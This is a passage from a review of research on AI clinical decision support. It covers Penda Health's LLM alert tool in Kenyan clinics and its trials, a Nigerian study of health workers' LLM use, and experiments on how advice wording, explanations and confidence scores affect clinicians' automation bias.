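In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Korom and colleagues reported about 60%, perhaps because they looked at a later period. Officers often skipped the tool when a case seemed familiar, which Obong'o and colleagues attribute partly to overconfidence. Some officers also lost confidence in the tool when it recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya or mistook a local cough syrup for an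 antibiotic.

When officers rated the tool's answers, 99.5% of their ratings were positive, but they often didn't act on the advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits in which an officer had asked for the longest form of advice. The officer changed nothing in the notes in 62% of these visits, and in 25% the officer kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the model.

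The reviewers found invented or inaccurate statements in 3.4% of the answers. In one, the model read "FGC", an officer's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". The reviewers also judged that 7.8% of the answers contained harmful recommendations, most often an inappropriate drug. Penda's quality team had found no harmful recommendations in an earlier audit of 100 answers. If the true rate were 7.8%, an audit of that size would find none about three times in 10,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards or saw different kinds of answers.

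Officers at least partly followed 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the helpful ones. This comparison may understate how well they judged advice. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the model had mostly left something out or endorsed a wrong test or treatment that the officer had already entered. Officers could follow that advice by leaving their plans unchanged, but they had to revise their plans to follow good advice. Later checks found no patients hurt by the harmful recommendations.

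### Version 2: a check that runs unasked

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that officers no longer had to ask it for help. Version 2 checks the notes whenever an officer fills in one of five fields (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and drugs) and moves to another part of the record. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

Green puts a tick on the screen. Yellow shows a bell, which the officer can click or ignore. Red opens a window that she has to acknowledge before continuing, but she can then leave her plan unchanged. On the scale used in this report, yellow is a passive alert and red is a soft stop.

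In one example from OpenAI's account of the project, *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), an officer diagnosed a patient with bacterial tonsillitis but did not mention the low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells in the blood test. Together, these results suggest a lack of iron. The model flagged the omission, and the officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

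Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In another early version, acknowledging a red alert counted as leaving a field. This triggered a new check of the unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert. The green tick was useful because without it, officers waited in case a warning was still coming.

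Penda sets the alert thresholds in its written instructions to the model, which include sample notes for each colour. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert because an officer can't choose tests sensibly without them. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red at first, but there were so many that Penda relaxed the threshold to avoid alert fatigue. It also stopped the tool from requiring blood pressure readings for every child, because its clinics don't routinely take them.

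Speed mattered more than having the most capable model, because an answer is of little use after the patient has left. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that slower reasoning models handle difficult health questions better. When many officers began using the tool at once, answers slowed down, and engineers had to rework the software to bring the average response time below three seconds.

### "Left in red" and shadow mode

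To find out whether officers acted on the alerts, Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where the model's last check of at least one part of the notes was red. When an officer corrects the problem, the model checks again and usually returns yellow or green. An officer who doesn't correct it may have missed the alert, dismissed it unread, or disagreed with it.

Penda could calculate the same figure for officers who didn't have the tool. Their software ran in shadow mode, so the model checked the notes and logged its answers but displayed nothing. The figure for these officers shows how many red alerts would have remained without any warnings. Most studies of overrides lack this comparison.

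However, this measure depends on the model's judgement. A visit stays red when an officer rightly rejects a red alert, but the officer can clear the alert just by entering text that satisfies the model. Korom and colleagues therefore compared the final colours with physicians' ratings of the same notes. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits whose treatment ended in red, 54% of those in yellow and 34% of those in green. For tests, the error rate was about 30% in all three groups.

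The colours are somewhat informative about treatment, but a green tick is weak reassurance. The physicians judged that one in three treatment plans with a green tick contained an error, which an officer who took the tick as approval would miss.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. The paper's headline total is 39,849 visits, but its two groups (20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without) add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

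During the first month, officers with the tool left almost as many visits in red as those without it, at 35 to 40%. Penda then began coaching the officers who had the tool. Respected colleagues explained how to use the alerts, and managers showed each officer her own left-in-red rate and how it ranked against her peers'. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. A system can therefore become more forceful without any change to its software. The pop-up was as easy to dismiss as before, but officers now knew that their managers were tracking the visits they left in red.

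The table shows how much less common errors were with the tool. The last two columns give the error rates implied by the paper's figures for the second period.

| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction after coaching began | Error rate without tool | Error rate with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 35% | 29% |
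| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 57% | 49% |

For the second period, the 95% confidence intervals were 6.9 to 24.2% for the reduction in diagnostic errors and 6.8 to 18.3% for the reduction in treatment errors. Adjusting for differences between officers and clinics barely changed either result.

Coaching may explain the larger effects in the second period, but Penda was also making the software faster and revising its instructions during the first month, and the officers were getting used to the tool. The difference could also be partly due to chance. If the tool's effect on treatment errors had stayed the same, a change at least as large as the one from 4% to 13% would occur about 7% of the time.

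### How far to trust the ratings

The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Two of them independently rated 1,387 of the visits, and their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement doesn't favour either group and tends to make a real difference between them harder to detect, so it is not a good reason to dismiss the result.

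A bias towards well-written notes is a more serious concern. The physician raters never saw the patients, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes, with a median of 600 characters at the end of the study compared with 490 for officers without it. If an officer asked about a symptom but didn't record the answer, a rater could count that as an error. The tool prompts officers to record these answers, so some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may reflect better records of the same care.

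Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the notes. One model's ratings showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors with the tool and the other's showed 19.1% fewer, compared with 12.7% fewer in the physicians' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have favoured notes that another language model had helped to improve.

OpenAI makes the model behind the tool and advised Penda on the tool's development. It also paid for the research, recruited the physician raters and took part in the analysis, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper. The random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much OpenAI's involvement could have influenced the results, but they don't replace an independent study.

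Officers with the tool also triggered fewer red alerts as the weeks passed. At the start, at least one part of their notes was red on the model's first check in 45% of visits. By the end this had fallen to 35%, while it stayed between 45 and 50% in shadow mode. Korom and colleagues conclude that officers were learning to avoid common mistakes. They may also have been learning which details satisfied the model. Penda could have distinguished these explanations by switching the alerts off and observing how the officers treated patients without them.

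The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. The extra time comes to about 48 officer-minutes for each treatment error prevented, although the tool also prevented other errors in that time. A later trial at the same clinics found a median of 11 minutes with or without the tool, so how much time the tool adds is uncertain.

### Two deaths and a small difference in recovery

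Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the rollout. Seven were about patients whose officers had the tool, and five were about other patients. Each group included one death.

The patient who died in the comparison group was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The software, running in shadow mode, had raised several red alerts about checking the heart and lungs more closely, but the officer could not see them. The patient who died in the other group was an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen. The software had recommended oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. This case came early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

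Korom and colleagues think both deaths could potentially have been prevented if clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. The alerts fit the patients' problems, but hindsight makes them look more decisive than they might have been at the time. Nearly half of all visits in shadow mode started with a red alert, so the colour alone would not have shown which patient was in danger.

The reports included no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but three in which it failed to prevent a mistake, including a prescription for a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

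Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of quality. Those given a drug that the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they were satisfied to leave with any medicine.

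### A trial that counted treatment failures

Penda's clinics then took part in a cluster-randomised trial designed to measure effects on patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without version 2 and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the research. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

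The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned the patients, and six Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

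It may seem odd that the raw figures slightly favour the control group while the adjusted ones favour the tool. This can happen when the two groups' patients come from different clinics. In this invented example, the tool reduces failures by a quarter at both clinics:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 135 of 3,000 (4.5%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | 60 of 3,000 (2%) |
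| Both clinics | 150 of 4,000 (3.75%) | 120 of 4,000 (3%) |

The tool group has more failures overall only because most of its patients attend the clinic where failure is more common. An adjusted analysis estimates what would happen if both groups had the same mix of clinics.

The real trial had a similar imbalance. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the tool group and 9% in the control group, while Pipeline supplied 2% and 13%. These gaps probably explain much of the reversal, though individual officers' failure rates may have contributed. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but with only 196 failures spread over 16 clinics and 103 officers, it depends more than is ideal on the statistical model.

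Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Because each clinic had so few failures, their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so most would favour the tool even if the clinics' own data were mixed.

### Alerts that were usually right and often half-followed

The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated 49.4% definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% mostly so, 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the rest neutral. By comparison, only 5.8% of alerts from the drug-alert system described earlier were both appropriate and relevant. The standards differ, though, because advice can be safe and appropriate without making much difference to the patient.

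Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who uses the tool, told NPR (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*) that she finds its recommendations helpful about half the time and that the others are seldom wrong. One helpful recommendation was a yellow alert about a four-month-old boy's fast heart rate. She had thought he had a cold, but when she listened to his heart, she heard a sign of a possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

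Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5% of red alerts, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%. The panel considered their decisions unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Some officers may have had good reasons that they did not write down, but the panel's ratings suggest that officers left a lot of useful advice unused.

The panel also rated notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34).

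More specific measures of care did not improve. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the tool group and 46% in the control group received correct antibiotic treatment, which meant no antibiotics for those who needed none. Officers with the tool diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5% for officers without it, and started treatment in 17% of new cases, compared with 24%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents per patient lower with the tool, more than the 4 cents that the model cost, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

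### Why patients did not clearly benefit

The trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit. Agweyu and colleagues say that failures were rarer than expected, but the control group's rate of 2.0% is what they had assumed. They had planned to detect a halving of that rate, which is a large effect to expect from a tool whose advice officers could ignore. If the true reduction was 23%, a trial would need about 40,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting it. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that it would take about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference, and the paper gives a figure above 100,000 for rare events such as hospital stays and deaths. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so finding enough patients would be easier than obtaining their consent and following them up.

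Another possible explanation is that care was already good. Penda already audits its clinics and gives officers feedback, which leaves less for the tool to improve. But the physicians in the earlier study found treatment errors in more than half of the visits conducted without the tool, so by their standards care could still have improved a lot.

Nobody pushed officers in the trial to act on the alerts, whereas the earlier study found its largest effects after coaching began. The lack of pressure may have weakened the tool's effect, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the panel still found better diagnoses and plans. The trial also began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended. Some of its control officers had probably just used the tool for weeks, and if they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would have shrunk.

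The most important explanation may be that many of the errors had little effect within two weeks. Physicians' ratings in the earlier study imply treatment errors in 57% of visits without the tool, yet treatment failed for only 2% of the trial's control patients. Many primary care patients have infections that clear up whatever the officer prescribes. Other errors cause harm later. Someone whose iron deficiency goes unnoticed may feel tired for months without counting as a treatment failure on day 14, and untreated high blood pressure can take years to cause a stroke. A longer trial might detect a benefit for these patients that the Kenyan trial could not.

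AI Consult's red alerts seem to have a high chance of being correct (*p* in the decision rule from the section on interruptions). The harm that each correct alert prevents (*H*) is uncertain. If that harm is usually small, even very accurate alerts will do little for patients.

### Better notes or better care?

Apart from the sepsis trial described earlier, few studies outside Penda have tested language models that check clinicians' work in live care. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* evaluated another Kenyan tool, AIFYA, in 550 cases at four facilities. Experts judged 75% of its recommendations correct, 15% partly correct and about one in ten wrong. The study was an early test of whether the tool was practical, and its accuracy results don't show that newborns fared better.

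A Nigerian study is more informative because doctors examined the same patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano. Each worker examined a patient, wrote a plan, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the patient independently and rated both plans without knowing which was revised. The workers' plans did not affect anyone's treatment.

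The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of visits they said the tool helped them provide better care. But the doctors found errors in 63% of the revised plans, almost the same as the 64% in the original plans. Slightly fewer revised plans left out a drug the patient needed, but tests the doctors considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

Laboratory results showed a similar pattern. After reading the model's comments, workers ordered fewer malaria tests for patients who did not have malaria, but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

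Academic doctors who later reviewed the notes of 59 patients found that the share of plans with errors was 15.8 percentage points lower after revision. The doctors who had examined those same patients found a drop of only 3.6 points, which could be due to chance. Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academics expected more benefit from the extra care the model recommended. The academics may have known more about long-term risks, or the doctors on site may have known better which treatments their patients would keep up.

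The Nigerian findings matter for the Kenyan results because the Kenyan evidence of fewer errors and better plans also comes from people who read notes. They don't prove that those improvements existed only in the notes. The Nigerian health workers had less training than Penda's officers, and they knew that a doctor would see every patient. The 59 patients were also an unusual group, chosen because the on-site doctors had given their original plans very poor ratings or seen a large change after revision. Even so, a reviewer who has only the notes can't tell whether a better-looking plan suits the patient.

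The Nigerian health workers were also poor at choosing which advice to follow. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, which were about as likely to move a worker's tests and prescriptions away from the doctor's choices as towards them. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. Making the advice harder to refuse would have changed more plans, but probably would not have improved them on average.

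## Do firmer wording and explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

A hospital can make its software's advice more persuasive without making it harder to refuse, by wording it as an instruction instead of a suggestion or by showing the reasons behind it. Penda's clinical officers often ignored good advice. Either change could make clinicians more likely to follow such advice, but also more likely to follow bad advice.

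As with hard stops, whether firmer wording is worthwhile depends largely on how often the advice is right. A study in which the software is always right would miss the harm firm wording can do when the advice is wrong.

### Firm wording for juniors, suggestions for seniors

The most direct research on firm wording comes from breast imaging. Francisco Calisto and his colleagues in Lisbon developed software that gives clinicians a second opinion on breast images. They compared two tones, "suggestive" and "imposing", as termed in the abstract of his doctoral thesis, printed in Instituto Superior Técnico's *Prova de Doutoramento do aluno Francisco Maria Galamba Ferrari Calisto* (2024). In an invented example, the suggestive version might read "this mass may be malignant" and the imposing one "this mass is malignant".

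In the team's 2023 experiment, 52 clinicians compared a conventional agent with one that adapted its assertiveness to their experience. According to Calisto's blog post *Personalized AI for Medical Diagnosis*, clinicians trusted the adaptive agent more and diagnosed faster and more accurately with it, especially novices. The team returned to the subject in *Personalized explanations for clinician-AI interaction in breast imaging diagnosis* (Calisto, Abrantes and colleagues, 2025). *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings as showing that junior clinicians benefit from assertive guidance, while experts prefer suggestions that respect their autonomy.

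The two papers probably don't independently confirm each other. Simbo AI's company summary of the later work, *Analyzing how personalized AI explanations enhance efficiency by significantly reducing diagnostic time*, also describes 52 clinicians and links to the same data repository as Calisto's post about the first paper.

It is also hard to attribute the improvement to firm wording because, according to Calisto's post, the adaptive agent adjusted both its tone and its explanations to suit the clinician. Junior doctors might have done better because the advice was firm, because it contained more useful detail, or because it was written for beginners. To separate these possible causes, researchers would have to give junior and senior doctors the same information in both tones.

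Neither the post nor the thesis abstract reports separate results for cases where the agent was right and cases where it was wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which novices were highly susceptible to incorrect AI advice, even when they described themselves as sceptical, because they lacked confidence in their own judgement. Junior doctors may therefore benefit most from firm wording when the software is right, but also be harmed most when it is wrong. A hospital that used firmer wording for less experienced doctors would be giving its most forceful advice to the people least able to spot a mistake in it.

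Lejeune and Burnay's 2025 working paper, *When AI Changes its Tone, Does Acceptance Follow?*, proposes an experiment to isolate the effect of tone but has no results. Hospital staff would read messages with identical content in nine tones, one of them neutral, and rate how far each deserves consideration in their professional reasoning. The experiment would measure acceptance, and a message that staff find more acceptable could still lead them to a worse decision.

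### Telling clinicians what to do, or what the software found

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) examined what can happen when firm advice is bad, in a larger experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about men in mental health emergencies, then chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The instructions were to call the police only if there was a risk of violence. The researchers varied the men's race and religion at random, so any consistent difference in participants' decisions between the groups would be a sign of bias.

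Participants who received no advice showed no bias toward calling the police for African-American and Muslim men. Others received advice from a language model that the researchers had deliberately trained to favour police involvement for these men. When the advice prescribed which kind of help to call, both clinicians and non-experts called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the advice only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed unbiased.

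The difference is striking because the flag and the recommendation implied the same action. Under their instructions, participants who believed the flag should have called the police. Perhaps participants who saw the flag reread the call summary for signs of violence, while those who saw a recommendation could skip that step.

A less encouraging explanation is that people paid little attention to the flags. In that case they would have ignored accurate flags too, much as clinicians at Vanderbilt seemed to ignore the suicide-risk warning in the summary panel. Adam and colleagues measured whether decisions differed by race and religion, which is a good test of resistance to a biased model but doesn't show how many useful warnings people would heed if they were worded descriptively.

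*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni and colleagues, 2025) reports a small trauma care experiment in which 35 clinicians from six health systems made treatment decisions about injured patients. They worked without AI support, with a summary of the patient's information, or with the summary and a recommendation. They were more likely to decide correctly with the summary and recommendation than with no support, but that comparison does not establish that the recommendation added much to the summary.

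The clinicians were also divided about whether they wanted recommendations. Timing was part of the difficulty. A trauma team learns more about the patient by the minute, so software that waits can make a better recommendation, but the team may already have acted by then. Firm wording suits a later recommendation better than an early one, because the team has the least time to question a recommendation that comes early.

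The two experiments are reasonably consistent. Recommendations seem to influence decisions more than descriptions do, which helps in trauma care if the software is usually right and causes harm if the model is biased. Neither experiment involved real patients, and clinicians do not normally decide whether to send police to a stranger's home. Still, Adam and colleagues' experiment is the better evidence about wording because it had many more participants and tested both forms of advice with the same flawed model.

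### Can an explanation expose a faulty model?

Explanations are meant to show doctors why the software recommends something, so that they can accept its good reasons and reject its bad ones. For medical images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the areas that most influenced the model. Other systems list the blood tests that raised a risk score, show similar past cases, or have a language model write an argument.

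Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested heat maps with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw some predictions from a sound model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to favour pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned about half the clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions, which could reveal that a biased model was relying on irrelevant parts of the chest X-ray.

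Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that level, in percentage points.

| What clinicians saw | Sound model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction and heat map | +4.4 | −9.1 |

The heat maps did little to protect clinicians from the biased model. Accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher with them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they could have lowered accuracy slightly or raised it a fair amount. About two thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, and training might have helped them read the heat maps more critically.

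The losses were also much larger than the gains. If clinicians used the biased model without heat maps for one patient in five and the sound model for the rest, the harm would cancel the benefit. With heat maps, this would happen at about one patient in three. These figures apply only to the models and patients in this experiment, but they show that a hidden fault can cancel the benefit of usually sound advice even when it affects a minority of patients.

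Explanations can also make advice more convincing whether or not it is right. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant. The assistant explained its advice either by highlighting the relevant part of the image or by showing similar images from past cases. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with highlighting and 85.3% with past cases. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with highlighting and 26.1% with past cases, a difference that could be due to chance.

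On these figures, highlighting is the better choice unless the assistant is wrong more than three quarters of the time. But it also led physicians to trust the advice more quickly, whether or not the advice was correct. The experiment compared one explanation with another, so it cannot show whether either is better than no explanation.

Language models make this problem worse because they can write a fluent justification for almost any diagnosis. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested such explanations with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians, who diagnosed skin conditions from images. With a language model's explanation, members of the public became more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Experienced physicians benefited in both cases, perhaps because they could check the explanation's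 specific claims against the image.

That result is more hopeful than Jabbour and colleagues' finding, and the two may be compatible. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model's output, but the doctor has to guess what the model detected there. A trained person can check a statement such as "the border is irregular" in a second or two, while a member of the public who doesn't know what an irregular border looks like has to take it on trust. We don't know whether junior doctors would behave more like the physicians or the public, and this gap is important because firm guidance seems to appeal strongly to novices.

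### More explanation, much the same accuracy

Several smaller studies found that explanations did little to improve accuracy even when the model was not deliberately faulty. In *The impact of AI explanations on clinicians’ trust and diagnostic accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians AI advice about breast cancer with varying levels of explanation. More explanation did not reliably increase their trust or improve their diagnoses.

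In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson and colleagues asked clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound scans. Their average error was 23.5 days on their own and 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate. Adding an explanation reduced the error to 14.3 days, but this further reduction was not statistically significant. Some clinicians did worse with the explanation than without it, so explanations could harm some users' accuracy even if they help on average.

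Doctors may not be able to tell whether an explanation is helping them. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran and colleagues, 2023) had 86 intensive care doctors choose drug doses for patients in written cases. The AI's suggestions changed the doses they chose, but suggestions with a simple explanation had no more influence than suggestions alone. The doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanation did not correlate with how much it had affected them. Doctors' liking for a system's explanations may therefore be a poor reason for a hospital to choose it.

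Zhu and colleagues found a related gap between confidence and accuracy when they tested AICare, a system that estimates risks for patients with end-stage kidney disease and for pregnant women who might give birth early. It charts a patient's risk over time, lists the factors that contribute most, compares the patient's results with other patients', and adds a recommendation written by a language model. Sixteen clinicians worked through cases with and without it. With AICare, they reported less mental effort (p = 0.023) and more confidence in their diagnoses (p = 0.018), but their accuracy was about the same.

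With 16 clinicians, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. If accuracy did not change, the extra confidence could do harm as well as good, because a more confident doctor may be less inclined to order another test or ask a colleague.

The same study suggests that the effect of explanations depends on how clinicians use them. Senior clinicians explored the underlying data more and took slightly longer, often trying to find fault with the model's reasoning. Juniors clicked through less of the data and used the display to organise their own analysis, although they probably had more to gain from checking the evidence the software made available.

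The explanations can also be poor. *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI* describes tests of heat maps for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the chest. Most methods located the pneumothorax no better than a baseline that marked the same average spot on every image. A correct diagnosis can come with a misleading heat map, because the map shows what influenced the model, which need not be the disease. The map could then lead a doctor to reject the correct diagnosis because the coloured area looks wrong.

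### What should the software show when it is unsure?

Many systems show a confidence score, such as "malignant, 85%". The score is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 85% of the cases given that score are malignant. A model calibrated for one hospital's patients may not be calibrated for another's, and a biased model can give a high score to a biased prediction.

Doctors seem to respond to these confidence scores much as they might to a change in wording. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan found that high scores increased clinicians' trust but led them to rely on the software too much, which lowered their accuracy. Low scores made them agree with it less and take longer to reach a diagnosis. The extra time is probably worthwhile when a case is doubtful. High scores are the problem because a doctor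 who sees "95%" has little reason to look for the one case in 20 that the model gets wrong.

Software can also flag doubtful suggestions. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) had 18 clinicians label medical terms in patients' notes, a clerical task somewhat like checking a draft. In one version, the software filled in suggested labels, 85% of which were correct. Another version showed the same suggestions and marked each as high or low confidence. The clinicians corrected many of the software's errors, but they took less initiative in adding what it had missed when it had already filled in suggestions. Each version had only three to five users, far too few to show whether the confidence flags helped.

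That loss of initiative points to a weakness in any flag. A flag draws attention to doubts about what the software suggested, but the doctor may still overlook what the software did not suggest. An unmarked image can persuade a doctor that nothing is wrong as effectively as a firm statement can. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports a study in which, on mammograms where the AI had missed a cancer, radiologists without AI had 32% higher sensitivity than those who used it. Software that finds nothing on a poor-quality image would do better to report the poor quality than to leave the image unmarked.

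The evidence supports firm recommendations only where a hospital has measured how often the advice is right in its own patients, and where following a wrong recommendation would do limited harm. For other advice, describing the findings seems safer. Instead of "treat for pneumonia", the screen might show "pneumonia and heart failure both fit; no heart ultrasound on record". This wording gives the doctor two claims to check and a test to consider, and it shows the software's uncertainty. Nobody has shown that it leads to better decisions than a plain recommendation with a confidence score, and it takes longer to read, which matters more in a trauma bay than in a clinic.

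Language models can also generate questions about the missing information. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes BODHI, a framework that makes models express doubt and seek context more often. The rate of appropriate clarifying questions rose from less than 8% to 97% in one model and from zero to about 74% in another. These figures don't show whether doctors answered the questions or made fewer errors as a result. Questions also take doctors' attention, as alerts do. If a model asked about a missing heart ultrasound for every patient with a cough, doctors would soon learn to type anything that dismissed the question.

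## What happens to clinicians' judgement when they rely on the system?

Wording and explanations affect how clinicians weigh a single piece of advice, but working with a system for months may also change how carefully they check its advice and how well they work without it. Automation bias, or relying on the software instead of checking, is well documented, though mostly in experiments with written cases and test images. Deskilling, the loss of unaided ability after working with an automated system, has much less evidence, and the studies disagree.

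### Why clinicians stop checking

Checking a system's output takes attention, and clinicians often have little to spare. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are multitasking, and when they are at the end of a shift.

Trust in a reliable system is partly reasonable. If checking an output takes 30 seconds, a doctor will find an error every five minutes on average when one output in ten is wrong. When one in 100 is wrong, finding an error takes 50 minutes, and nearly all of that time will seem wasted. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) notes that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, which makes clinicians less able to detect the remaining failures.

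A more accurate system can be safer even if doctors catch fewer of its errors. If a system is wrong one time in ten and doctors catch 70% of its errors, they miss three wrong outputs in every 100. With a system that is wrong one time in 100, they miss only one, even if they never check.

The effort of checking also depends on the task. A doctor can confirm a drug interaction from the drug list, but to check a suggested diagnosis she may have to work through the whole case again. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that people defer more to an output when it is harder to verify. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes participants who followed the system even after opening enough information to see that it was wrong. A log showing that a doctor opened the drug reference is therefore weak evidence that she checked the advice.

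Clinicians may also feel that the software shares responsibility for the decision. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Allan Tucker points out that a doctor who overrules the AI and makes a mistake has to defend that choice, so agreeing can seem less risky.

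Some of this deference has little to do with the advice coming from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from what they believed was either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Counting the decisions that advice spoils and corrects

Researchers can measure automation bias by asking clinicians for a decision before and after they see the system's advice, then counting the decisions that changed from right to wrong after wrong advice. This count alone would make almost any system look harmful, so they also need to count the decisions that the advice corrected.

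In this invented example, doctors get 150 of 200 decisions right on their own, and the software gets 170 of the same 200 right.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 130 cases: all stay right | 20 cases: 8 become wrong |
| Doctor wrong at first | 40 cases: 18 become right | 10 cases: all stay wrong |

The advice corrects 18 decisions and spoils eight, so the doctors make 160 right decisions instead of 150. The rate of automation bias is 4% (8 of all 200 decisions) or 40% (8 of the 20 in which wrong advice contradicted a doctor who was right). The 4% rate measures how often the advice spoils a decision, while the 40% rate measures how often doctors who were right give in to wrong advice. The first rate may be low only because the software was rarely wrong.

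These doctors are not good at telling right advice from wrong. When the software disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 45% of the time if it was right and 40% of the time if it was wrong. They benefited only because the software was right in 40 of the 60 disagreements in which one side was right. At a hospital where it was right in only 20 of the 60, doctors who switched at the same rates would correct nine wrong decisions and abandon 16 right ones.

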